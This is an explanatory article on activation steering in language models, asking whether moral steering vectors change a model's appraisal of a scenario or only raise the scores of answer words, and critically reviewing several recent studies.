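# Whether steering changes a language model's moral appraisal or only its answer words

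## Steering, moral verdicts and the two readings of a shifted answer

Activation steering changes a language model's output by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it runs. The prompt and the trained weights stay the same. Researchers have used the method on truthfulness, refusal, sentiment and personality, and more recently on moral judgment. With a suitable vector, a model that called an action "acceptable" will call it "wrong".

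The researchers may have found and changed the model's moral evaluation of the action, or they may only have made the word "wrong" more likely. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces a word.

### From prompt to answer word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba that is often used in this research, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers.

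*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of what happens in between. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Anything added to the stream, including a steering vector, stays there unless a later layer removes it.

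After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. When a prompt ends in a question, the first word of the answer comes from the final vector at the last prompt token, called the decision token.

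### Building the vector

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran two prompts, "Love" and "Hate", through a model. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

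Most later work averages over many prompts. Researchers write one set that has some property and a second set that lacks it or has the opposite, record the activations for both, and take the difference of the two averages:

v = (mean activation on the first set) − (mean activation on the second set)

Steering then adds αv to the residual stream vector h, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction.

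Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that this average minimises, among all fixed vectors, the mean squared distance between the shifted activations of the second set and their partners in the first. The theorem concerns only distances between activations, and v captures whatever differs on average between the two sets. If the "wrong" prompts also run longer or sound angrier, v includes those differences too.

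A steering vector can also pick up answer words from the prompts used to build it. Im and Li describe a common method in which both prompts of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. Unless the researchers balance the letters, part of the vector will be a preference for a letter. Moral vectors vary in how exposed they are to this problem. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built theirs from short vignettes, about 200 per category, contrasting violations of care, for instance, with other moral violations or mere breaches of social norms, so the two sides differ in what happens in the vignette. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained a linear classifier on activations at the decision token to separate questions that call for a permissive answer from questions that call for a prohibitive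 one. The model is about to answer at that point, so the activations may already favour the word "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the classifier could have picked up the words, the judgment or a mixture.

### Layer, strength and position

Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL with a vector for weddings and found that steering already worked at the first layer, improved up to layer 6 and then declined. Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 10 of 28, where the two classes of question were furthest apart relative to their spread. The choice of layer matters for interpreting a shifted answer, because a vector added early can affect what the model computes about the scenario in many later layers. If the vector is added near the end, it has few layers left to influence, so more of its effect must come from changing the output scores directly.

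The value of α means little by itself, because the typical length of the residual stream differs between models and even with numerical precision. Shi therefore reports the length of the added vector relative to the average length of the stream. This ratio is roughly 0.14 both for α = 60 in Qwen2.5-7B and for α = 2 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Steering has no effect when it is too weak and ruins the text when it is too strong. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain why using a simplified transformer, and they check the result on eleven language models. As the steering strength α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than the rest. Steering is usable at intermediate strengths, before the probability collapses onto a handful of tokens. Their proof treats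 a concept as a set of vocabulary words, an assumption they admit is unrealistic. Under that assumption, strengthening a concept is the same as making its words more probable. The theory is therefore a good guide to choosing α, but it can't show whether a moral vector changes the model's appraisal or only its words.

Steering can also be applied at different places in the text. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four options: every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every output token, or all prompt and output tokens. The tolerable steering strength depends heavily on the option. For a Llama model, the largest multiplier used was 80 at the last prompt token alone, 5 across all prompt tokens and 3 across the whole text.

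Shi steered only at the decision token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a vector added there cannot change what the model computed at earlier positions while processing the scenario. It can only affect how the model gets from those computations to its answer. The remaining layers could still form a different appraisal at the last position, but steering there has less scope to change the appraisal than the phrase "changing the model's moral judgment" suggests.

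### Measuring a verdict

To measure a verdict, researchers usually compare the logits of two opposed answer words at the decision token. For "wrong" and "acceptable" the logit gap is

gap = logit("wrong") − logit("acceptable") = log [ P("wrong") / P("acceptable") ]

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. The effect of steering is the gap with the vector minus the gap without it, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines it. Logits are more practical than probabilities here. The model gave the "acceptable" side a probability below 0.1 on 59 per cent of Shi's benchmark questions, and in that range a large change in the logits barely changes the probability.

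Shi pooled several words on each side, comparing "acceptable" and "yes" (capitalised or not) with "unacceptable" and "no". In one group of 60 questions, a steering vector moved the gap between the two sides towards "acceptable" by 2.0 on average, multiplying the odds by about 7.6. But Shi's question templates all end by asking whether the action is acceptable, so "yes" always counts as permissive, and a vector that only made the model more likely to say "yes" would score as a shift in moral judgment.

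Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, notes that the verdict, the answer word and the printed position of the option coincide in one token in a yes/no question, so a changed answer may reflect any of the three. Huang tested ten commercial models on moral dilemmas, without steering them, and varied these factors independently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no", on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and a pull close to zero towards either verdict itself. If a model can favour a word regardless of what it means in the question, a steering vector can presumably strengthen or weaken that bias.

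### Two claims about cause

A steering effect is *concept-level* if the added vector changes the verdict by changing the model's appraisal of the scenario. It is an *answer-token* effect if the vector raises the scores of particular words or options, regardless of what they mean in the question, without changing the appraisal.

"Appraisal" here means an internal state that depends on what happened in the scenario and could influence the model's verdicts, reasons and choices alike. A model could have such a state without understanding morality or caring about theft. It could also lack one and produce its verdicts and reasons through separate processes that tend to agree.

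Both definitions concern how an intervention produces its effect, which cannot be inferred from the size of the shift. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, take their standard from the philosophy of causation: an intervention supports a claim about a variable only if it affects the outcome through that variable alone. Steering vectors easily fail this standard. An instruction to reason as a Kantian both asks for an ethical framework and specifies which one, while a neutral instruction does neither. When Xu and Sun built vectors from such instructions for Kantian and utilitarian ethics, each vector moved the scores for both frameworks alike. They suggest that a vector controls whatever differed between its two prompt sets, regardless of its name.

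Researchers have defended versions of both readings. Yu, Yi and colleagues found that answers to a moral questionnaire changed almost linearly with steering strength, and took this as evidence of a causal connection between moral representations and moral outputs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in the probability the model assigns to a concept, such as a persona, before it sees any evidence in the prompt. "Yes" matches the persona on half of their test items and "no" on the other half, so a vector that only made "yes" more likely would do little to increase persona-matching answers on average.

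On the other side, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that vectors for correctness, safety or social bias act on the model's existing probabilities over answers, and that researchers are wrong to treat them as controls for those concepts. This claim is broader than the answer-token reading because it groups every wording of an answer together. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) met the same ambiguity when changing the prompt rather than the activations. A sympathetic retelling of an event can change a model's "no" to a "yes", either because the sympathetic words act on the final scores or because the framing affects the judgment through the middle layers. A vector might also change an evaluation that is real but not specifically moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini,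 2026) raises this possibility by showing that the same attention components carry verdicts on theft, rudeness and imprudence.

### The clerk and the missing ten pounds

Suppose a shop clerk sees a colleague take £10 from the till and alters the day's receipts so that the owner won't notice. A researcher describes this to a model and asks whether what the clerk did was acceptable or wrong. Without steering, "acceptable" has a logit of 4.0 and "wrong" has 3.1, so the gap ("wrong" minus "acceptable") is −0.9. With steering, the logits are 3.4 and 4.6, and the gap is +1.2. (The numbers are invented, though the shift of 2.1 is close to the one Shi measured.) Both readings explain the flipped verdict equally well, but they predict different results when the researcher asks in some other way.

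| Request | If steering changed the appraisal | If steering only raised answer words |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the act from 0 (fine) to 10 (very wrong) | The rating rises | The rating stays put, unless the vector happens to favour certain digits |
| Choose A or B, with "acceptable" and "wrong" swapping places between trials | The letter next to "wrong" gains in both orders | Neither letter gains, or the same letter gains in both orders |
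| "Was it wrong?" and, separately, "Was it acceptable?" | "Yes" gains on the first question and "no" on the second | The same word gains on both questions, or neither moves |
| Explain the judgment in a few sentences | The reasons shift, with more about deceiving the owner and less about the small sum | The reasons stay as they were, or simply fit a verdict word already on the page |
| The clerk later asks for help with a cover story | The model helps less readily | The model helps as readily as before |

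The rows are not equally good evidence. Reversing the yes/no question only works if the researcher looks at both versions, because a vector that makes "no" more likely everywhere looks like stern moral judgment on "Was it acceptable?" and like leniency on "Was it wrong?". With option letters, the word "wrong" still appears in the prompt beside its letter, and a vector tied to that word might draw attention to that line without changing the appraisal. A model that has already answered "wrong" will tend to give reasons for that verdict whatever caused it, so it is better to ask for the reasons first. In the cover story test, a vector that makes refusals more likely in general would produce the same result as a harsher view of the clerk.

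An unchanged answer can also mislead. If the unsteered model already rates the act 9 out of 10, or would never help with a cover story, a real change in its appraisal would not show in its answer. The scenario has to be one where the model could answer either way.

Some researchers avoid verdict words by asking models which of two actions they would take. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions, then averaged the 60 answers for each scenario. Averaging cancels a bias toward an option because of its position. It would also hide a steering effect that was strong in one form of the question and absent in the other two, so a test of the two readings has to report each form separately.

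A single steering vector can change both the model's appraisal and its preference for an answer word, because a difference of means contains everything that differed between its two prompt sets. Suppose steering raises the gap between "yes" and "no" by 2.0 on "Was it wrong?" and by 0.8 on "Was it acceptable?". If steering had changed only the appraisal, the second gap would have fallen by 2.0, and if it had only favored the word "yes", the second gap would have risen by 2.0. If the two effects simply add, and each has the same size in both questions, then 1.4 of the 2.0 increase on the first question comes from the preference for "yes" and 0.6 from the changed appraisal. Interpreting a real moral vector requires knowing the ratio between these two effects.

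## The view that steering changes how the model appraises the scenario

The best evidence for a concept-level effect comes from vectors that transfer to a different kind of task. Suppose researchers build a vector from short descriptions of people hurting one another, then add it while a model fills in a questionnaire about values, and the ratings change. The descriptions contain no questions or answers, so the vector can't have picked up a preference for certain answers from them. If the ratings also move in the direction that moral psychology predicts, and move further at higher steering strengths, the natural explanation is that the vector acts on something the model uses for moral questions generally.

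Yu and colleagues defend this explanation and describe their results as "construct-level interventions on moral-cognitive representations". Sauter and Schirmer report a similar pattern for choices between actions. They built vectors by adding context to a scenario, and these vectors shifted the model's preferences on the original scenario much as the added context did.

### From vignettes to a moral questionnaire

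Yu and colleagues use Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from psychology and sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists have written one-sentence scenes that violate each foundation. In one, a girl laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. Yu and colleagues had a language model write more scenes in the same style, and 39 people rated the old and new scenes for wrongness. The averages were 3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale, close enough to pass a test of equivalence.

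The researchers contrasted each moral foundation's scenes with scenes that only breach social norms. Both kinds of scene show someone misbehaving, so the contrast should largely cancel out whatever they share, including a general sense of misbehavior.

To check the vectors on ordinary writing, the researchers took Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's activation lay along the matching vector. The posts separated slightly in the expected direction. In a typical base model (one trained only to predict text), a post about authority outscored a comparison post about 61 per cent of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent.

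The steering experiments covered 14 models: seven from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The models rated statements from a standard survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), on a scale from 1 to 5. The score for each statement was an expected rating, computed from the probabilities of the five number tokens:

expected rating = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

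A vector can therefore raise the score without changing the model's most likely answer. The added vector was at most 20 per cent of the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each unit of added length raised the care score by 0.24 points, fairness and sanctity by 0.19 each, loyalty by 0.08 and authority by 0.04. Yu and colleagues suggest that training a model to be obedient and helpful blends authority and loyalty into its representation of ordinary social norms, so that subtracting the norm scenes removes most of their signal.

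They tested this idea with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into many narrower features. Steering along the ten features closest to a foundation's vector had a steeper effect than steering along the vector itself in 17 of 20 cases, which suggests that the weaker foundations were still present in the model and could be steered. The features near Llama's care vector include graphic descriptions of suffering, which fits a moral reading, but those near its authority vector include organisational management systems and mentions of assistants as a job title. A vector made of such features may have more to do with the subject of authority than with whether people ought to respect it.

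Across all the models, 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation showed a positive, nearly linear response. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest positive slope among those where a straight line fitted well. Almost any smooth response looks straight over a small enough range, and with dozens of layers to choose from, even an arbitrary vector would often produce a positive slope in at least one. The count would be more informative if it were compared with the count for random vectors put through the same search.

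Another problem is that they scored each vector on the subscale that matched it, such as the care vector on care. A vector that made high numbers more likely on every statement would also raise the care score, so it would pass the test.

Damage to the model is a less likely explanation. In the 11 models tested, steering within the 20 per cent limit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 2.25 percentage points. The exam is uninformative for the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-30B, which scored 26 per cent without steering, when guessing among four options gives 25. Both failures among the 70 combinations came from this model. The researchers read every answer from the next token alone, and this model may not give usable answers in that form.

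### Transfer to a second theory

A harder test used the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-21), which comes from a different branch of psychology, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each item is rated from 1 to 6. People who care most about individual welfare tend to score high on universalism and benevolence, while those who care most about group order tend to score high on tradition and conformity. Yu and colleagues built a new vector by subtracting the authority scenes from the care scenes. Adding it should raise the model's universalism and benevolence scores, lower its tradition and conformity scores, and make it place itself further to the left on a single question about political ideology.

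This design addresses some of the problems with numerical ratings. The standard scoring of the PVQ-21 subtracts a respondent's average rating from every item, so a vector that raised all ratings equally would not change the scores. To produce the predicted pattern, a vector has to shift the ratings for some values more than others.

The slope had the expected sign in 64 of 84 cases (76 per cent), but most of the shifts are tiny and the models vary a great deal. The table converts the published slopes into the change in rating-scale points at the greatest steering strength.

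| Model | Universalism (should rise) | Conformity (should fall) | Conservative self-placement (should fall) | Correct signs out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | +0.18 | −0.22 | −0.14 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | +0.07 | −0.24 | +0.01 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | +0.003 | −0.01 | +0.04 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B, base | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0 |

Counting correct signs gives a shift of 0.003 points the same weight as one of 0.2. The 84 cases also overlap, because two of the six value scores per model are composites that include the others. Of the 21 shifts of at least 0.05 points, 19 are in the predicted direction. This supports the view better than the 76 per cent does, but 17 of the 19 come from only three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B.

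Answers to the ideology question moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise of a single item and to the training that teaches chat models not to take political sides. The second explanation fits four instruction-trained models whose answers did not move at all, but not the six whose answers moved towards the conservative end, because four of those six are base models, which never had that training.

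Even where the transfer works, the vector may be making all of a model's ratings more extreme rather than changing its appraisal. If the model already rates benevolence high and conformity low, this would raise its benevolence rating and lower its conformity rating. Comparing the shifts with each model's unsteered ratings would show whether this is happening.

### Steering how the model takes the question

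Shi varied the wording of the question, with two versions for each scenario. One cited a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and the other asked the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. Both then asked whether the action was acceptable. According to the source benchmark, the correct answer was "acceptable" for half the items and "unacceptable" for the other half. Combining question wording with correct answer gives four groups of 180 training examples each.

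Besides the verdict direction, which separates acceptable from unacceptable, Shi extracted a framing direction, which separates rule questions from outcome questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, an example's position along the framing direction had a correlation of 0.90 with framing and 0.03 with the correct verdict, while its position along the verdict direction had a correlation of 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with framing. Positions along the two directions were nearly uncorrelated (0.03), and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. So these models do not seem to combine whether a question cites a rule and whether an action is forbidden into a single scale of strictness.

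The verdict direction provides some unexpected support for the appraisal view. A classifier reading it matched the benchmark's verdicts on every test question, while the model's own answers matched them only 61 per cent of the time, so the direction can't just represent the word the model is about to produce. It might represent an evaluation that the answer doesn't follow, or it might reflect clues in the wording, since the questions follow templates and come from four sources that are worded differently.

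Wording explains a good part of the framing result. Simple classifiers that only count words also identified the framing perfectly on the benchmark questions. On 32 hand-written items with new phrasing, the activation classifier got 19 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A hand-made keyword detector got 24. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question, not that they have absorbed a style of moral reasoning.

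The framing direction nevertheless had a large effect on verdicts. At a strength of 40, it moved the logit gap by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random vectors of the same length. Rewriting the question to ask about rules instead of outcomes moved the gap by a similar amount. On this view, steering had the same effect as reframing the question, which can reasonably lead to a different judgment.

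If steering changed the model's appraisal, the verdict direction should have been more effective than the framing direction, but it wasn't. On rule-framed questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", the verdict direction moved the gap towards "acceptable" by 1.1, while the framing direction moved it by 2.0. On the matching outcome-framed questions, the verdict direction moved the gap away from "acceptable" by 0.4.

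### The ten conflict pairs

Shi's main argument for a specifically moral effect relies on ten pairs of questions in which the two framings call for opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare drug and must choose between a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. The question is whether giving the drug to the older patient is acceptable. The rule-framed version adds that the first-come-first-served rule must be followed, which makes the correct answer yes. The outcome-framed version adds that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life, which makes the correct answer no.

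Steering along the framing direction raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from 4 out of 10 to 7 out of 10. On the outcome-framed questions, no answer changed and accuracy stayed at 8 out of 10. Shi infers that the vector can't be a general push towards "acceptable", because that would have flipped answers under both framings.

The inference fails because the logit gap on the outcome-framed questions also shifted towards "acceptable". It moved by 2.61 on average, which Shi describes as comparable to the shift on the rule-framed questions. An answer flips only when the gap crosses zero. If steering added 2.6 to every gap, a rule-framed question that started at −1.5 would end at +1.1, and its answer would change to "acceptable". An outcome-framed question that started at −4.0 would end at −1.4, and its answer would stay "unacceptable". If the correct answers in the other nine pairs are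 arranged like those in the doctor's pair, a uniform shift would correct mistakes on rule-framed questions and leave confident answers to outcome-framed questions unchanged, which is the pattern in the data. Shi concedes this by calling the missing flips "consistent with a ceiling effect".

The numbers are also very small. If all 20 questions were equally likely to flip, three random flips would all be on rule-framed questions about one time in ten. Since Shi's eight-word measure always counts "yes" as permissive, a vector that made "yes" more likely would have produced the same shifts.

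### A contradiction over the sign

The average shifts in the four groups of benchmark questions should show whether the framing vector is a general push towards acceptance. The discussion section of *Rule vs. Consequence* states that steering at +60 raises the score for "acceptable" in all four groups, but the paper's two sets of results for layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B conflict on this point.

| Framing and correct answer | Main results | Layer-by-layer results, strength +60 |
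|---|---|---|
| Rule, acceptable | +2.03 at strength +60 | −1.08 |
| Rule, unacceptable | +2.88 at strength +60 | −0.08 |
| Outcome, acceptable | −0.64 at strength −60 | +0.92 |
| Outcome, unacceptable | −1.38 at strength −60 | +1.21 |

The main results include the outcome-framed groups only at −60, so they support the statement only if reversing the vector reverses its effect. That is plausible, and another result supports it. Shi reports an average shift of +2.24 at +60 across all the questions whose correct answer is "acceptable". Each framing contributes 60 of these questions, so the outcome-framed half must have moved by about +2.5.

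The layer-by-layer results are inconsistent with all of this. They use the same steering direction, layer and strength, yet show a shift of −1.08 instead of +2.03 on rule-framed questions whose correct answer is "acceptable". The paper does not explain the difference.

The two sets of numbers support opposite conclusions. In the main results, the vector pushes every group towards "acceptable" by a broadly similar amount, which is the general push that the conflict pairs were supposed to rule out. In the layer-by-layer results, the direction of the push depends on the framing, which does rule out a uniform push. But in that case accuracy on the rule-framed conflict questions should have stayed the same or fallen, and it rose. The experiment can't count as evidence against a general push until someone reruns it.

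Removing both directions at layer 10 had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. Shi attributes this to the same information being available elsewhere in the network. When a prompt didn't specify a framing, the model's position along the framing direction had no relation to the style of reasoning it then used (a correlation of −0.06). Adding the vector is enough to change the model's verdicts, but these results don't show that its unsteered verdicts depend on that vector.

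### Steering free continuations

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied text continuations, so the results depend less on a few answer words. Each direction came from pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. In a model with about a billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between the directions for six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) was 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Six non-moral directions built the same way, for properties such as tense and sentiment, averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore share a component, as we would expect if several moral concerns fed into a common appraisal. That component could also be emotional charge, a possibility Reblitz-Richardson leaves open.

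The steering checks used a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, and measured specificity, which is the effect on continuations for the foundation in question minus the average effect on continuations for the others. The matched subscales of the MFQ-2 don't include this comparison. Adding a foundation's direction gave a specificity of 0.08 at strength 1, 0.61 at strength 5 and 3.59 at strength 20. Removing a direction harmed continuations for its own foundation more than the rest, with a specificity of −0.12 at layer 4 and −0.32 at layer 14, whereas removal made no selective difference in Shi's experiment.

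Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks "preliminary" and "uncontrolled". They include no random directions for comparison, and the largest effects occur at strengths that push the activations outside their normal range. The checks also may not measure appraisal, because steering along a direction that separates sentences about betrayal from neutral sentences may make the model write more about betrayal without making it judge betrayal more harshly.

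### What the view still has to show

If steering changes a model's appraisal, its effect should depend on what happened in the scenario. Steering towards care should make the model judge the shop clerk more harshly if the missing £10 left a colleague unable to buy lunch, but should make little difference to its judgment of a clerk who counts the till and goes home. A vector that only favours the word "wrong" would make that answer more likely in both cases. Shi's main results allow a rough comparison of this kind because the benchmark includes harmless acts, such as throwing away rotten fruit. Answers to the rule-framed questions moved towards "acceptable" by 2.0 when the act was acceptable and by 2.9 when it wasn't, so most of the shift did not depend on whether anyone had done wrong.

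The vectors also need to be specific, so a care vector should change judgments about cruelty more than judgments about disloyalty. The vectors that Xu and Sun built for competing ethical frameworks failed a similar test. Some moral vectors may be unable to pass such a test, since in all 14 models that Yu and colleagues studied, the loyalty and authority directions barely separated posts about loyalty from posts about authority.

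Where researchers add the vector also matters. Yu and colleagues, like Shi, steered only at the last token of the prompt. If steering changes how a model appraises a scenario, adding the vector only at the tokens that describe the scenario should be enough to change the verdict. Researchers could then reverse the rating scale, so that 1 means strong agreement, or reverse the question, as others have done with a direction for harmfulness. A care vector that acts on the appraisal would then lower the numbers it previously raised.

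## The view that steering only makes certain answers more likely

A steering vector can make a model answer "wrong" more often even if no later layer responds to it, because the vector itself reaches the unembedding and raises the scores of the words it points towards. On the answer-token reading, this and similar effects explain most of what researchers report as moral steering.

### The direct route

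Just before the unembedding, the model normalises the final vector by dividing it by a scale s, which grows with the vector's length. Let u_wrong and u_acceptable be the unembedding rows for the two answer words, with the normalisation's learned multipliers included. If s stays fixed, adding αv changes the logit gap directly by

direct shift = α v·(u_wrong − u_acceptable) / s

Suppose α is 8, the dot product is 0.15 and s is 1. The direct shift is then 8 × 0.15 = 1.2. If the gap moved by 3.0 in total, the direct route produced 40 per cent of that movement and the later layers produced the other 1.8.

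Holding s fixed is a simplification. If the added vector lengthened the stream enough to raise s from 1 to 1.1, an existing gap of −0.9 would shrink to about −0.82, regardless of the vector's direction. Fixing s excludes this shrinkage from the direct term.

The formula contains nothing about the scenario, so with s fixed the vector adds the same 1.2 whatever the clerk did.

A vector that only makes certain words more likely can still seem to change how a model reasons. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and a fully trained one. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt without using the vector, they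 recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. Researchers usually measure a moral verdict at the first word of the answer, which is also where this vector had its main effect.

### Why the other 1.8 need not come from a changed appraisal

Later layers can also turn a vector into a preference for particular words. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at Qwen's next-to-last layer, where part of its effect went straight to the output and the rest passed through the last layer's feed-forward part. The vector still worked by promoting words: "To" again, "calculations" in place of "solution", and the symbol that opens a Python comment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a trained vector at layer 29 that produces a general preference for "YES", which becomes prominent only in layers 33 to 36. On a yes/no moral question, a preference that emerged in later layers would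 count towards the indirect 1.8 even though it had nothing to do with the scenario.

Even a vector added at a much earlier layer may only make certain answers more likely. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector at each layer of Qwen and compared the average shifts they caused at the final layer. Among the vectors for all layers but the last, every pair of shifts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, so vectors added at very different depths pushed the output in much the same direction.

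An experiment in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this view more directly. The researchers steered models towards one software tool, such as a news search, when the user's request called for another, such as a weather report. Four of the 15 tools had names beginning with "get". Steering at the last layer never switched a request from one of these four to another, because it can only change the first token of the name, and that token was already "get". After the researchers renamed the tools so that each began differently, these switches succeeded about as often as the others.

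If steering in the middle layers changed the model's choice of tool, it should also switch the model between tools whose names both start with "get", since the model can use the altered state when it writes the rest of the name. It did not do so at the usual strength. At nearly three times that strength, it switched between these tools in 24 of 36 trials on Gemma 3 4B, but in only two on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3 4B. So in two of the three models, steering did little more than select the first word of the name, even though it could affect many later layers.

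### How a vector comes to favour a letter

Unbalanced multiple-choice questions leave a preference for one answer letter in a steering vector. Let ℓ be the average difference between a model's activations after "A" and after "B". If the target answer is A in a fraction p of the questions, the vector contains (2p − 1)ℓ, which is zero only when p is one half. *CBMAS* (2026) describes a vector for supportive replies, computed as the average difference between activations on prompts ending "I choose (A)", the supportive option, and prompts ending "I choose (B)", the unsupportive one. Here p is 1, so the vector contains all of ℓ.

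Balancing the letters removes this term but doesn't solve the problem. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, balanced both the letters and the words "Yes" and "No" when they built vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes. Steering still worked better towards one letter than the other. The favoured letter was B on a dataset about accepting a change of goals and A on one about the model's knowledge of itself. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for A or B would not remove this bias, because the bias is in how far steering moves an answer.

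Suppose a vector moves the gap by 1.0 towards the target behaviour and by 1.5 towards the letter B. The gap then moves 2.5 in the intended direction when the target answer is B, but 0.5 the wrong way when it is A. Tan and colleagues found several datasets in which the gap moved the wrong way on almost half the questions. The letter and the yes/no wording explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

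Later work suggests that answer letters are only part of the problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 such datasets in seven ways. Some of their prompts stopped before the answer letter and used instructions or worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour. The seven vectors for the same dataset often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They worked about equally well, but steering still shifted answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions.

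Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of prompts pointed in similar directions. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering fails when no single direction captures the behaviour well. That explanation doesn't depend on answer letters, but these experiments also measured success only by the scores of two answer tokens.

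### Answer mass

A vector might also favour whole answers to which the model already gives a high probability, however they are worded. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* develops this idea. "Wrong", "It was wrong" and "He shouldn't have done it" all condemn the clerk, for example. Yu, Li and colleagues group all the continuations that give the same answer and call their total probability the answer's mass. When each option has its own letter, an answer's mass is its letter's share of the probability, and the log of the ratio of two masses equals the logit gap. The unsteered gap of −0.9 in the clerk example gives "acceptable" a mass of 0.71 and "wrong" 0.29.

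Their hypothesis is that directions which researchers label as correctness, safety or social bias really track mass. Before the model answers, its activations should reveal how concentrated the mass is on a few answers. After it has written an answer, they should reveal how much mass that answer had. For steering, the prediction concerns a vector that points from less likely answers towards more likely ones. If answer a starts with more mass than answer b, adding the vector should widen the difference:

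log [m′(a) / m′(b)] > log [m(a) / m(b)]

Here m is the mass before steering and m′ is the mass after. The same vector should therefore strengthen whichever answer the model already preferred.

They tested this on the base version of Gemma-3-4B with two benchmarks: BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safety. To build each vector, they subtracted the activations at the end of wrong answers from those at the end of correct ones. They used 100 questions from BBQ and 300 from SafetyBench, all ones where the model gave the correct answer more probability.

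The researchers then added the vector while the model scored the full text of each answer. Steering gave more help to whichever answer started with more probability mass, whether it was correct or wrong. This happened on both benchmarks, with the same vector, layer and strengths in each comparison. A vector for correctness should have favoured the correct answer in both cases.

Yu, Li and colleagues also built a second set of vectors from questions where the wrong answer had more probability mass, still subtracting wrong from correct. In a two-dimensional projection, these vectors pointed in nearly the opposite direction from the first set in both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The two sets may still share a component in the thousands of dimensions the projection leaves out, and the comparison doesn't test how the second set steers.

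Results from linear classifiers also fit this view. The researchers trained some classifiers only on pairs of wrong answers, teaching them to score the more likely one higher. On a set of school science questions, the classifier for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest average probability per token succeeded 50 per cent of the time. A direction can therefore seem to represent correctness when it only represents how likely an answer is under the model.

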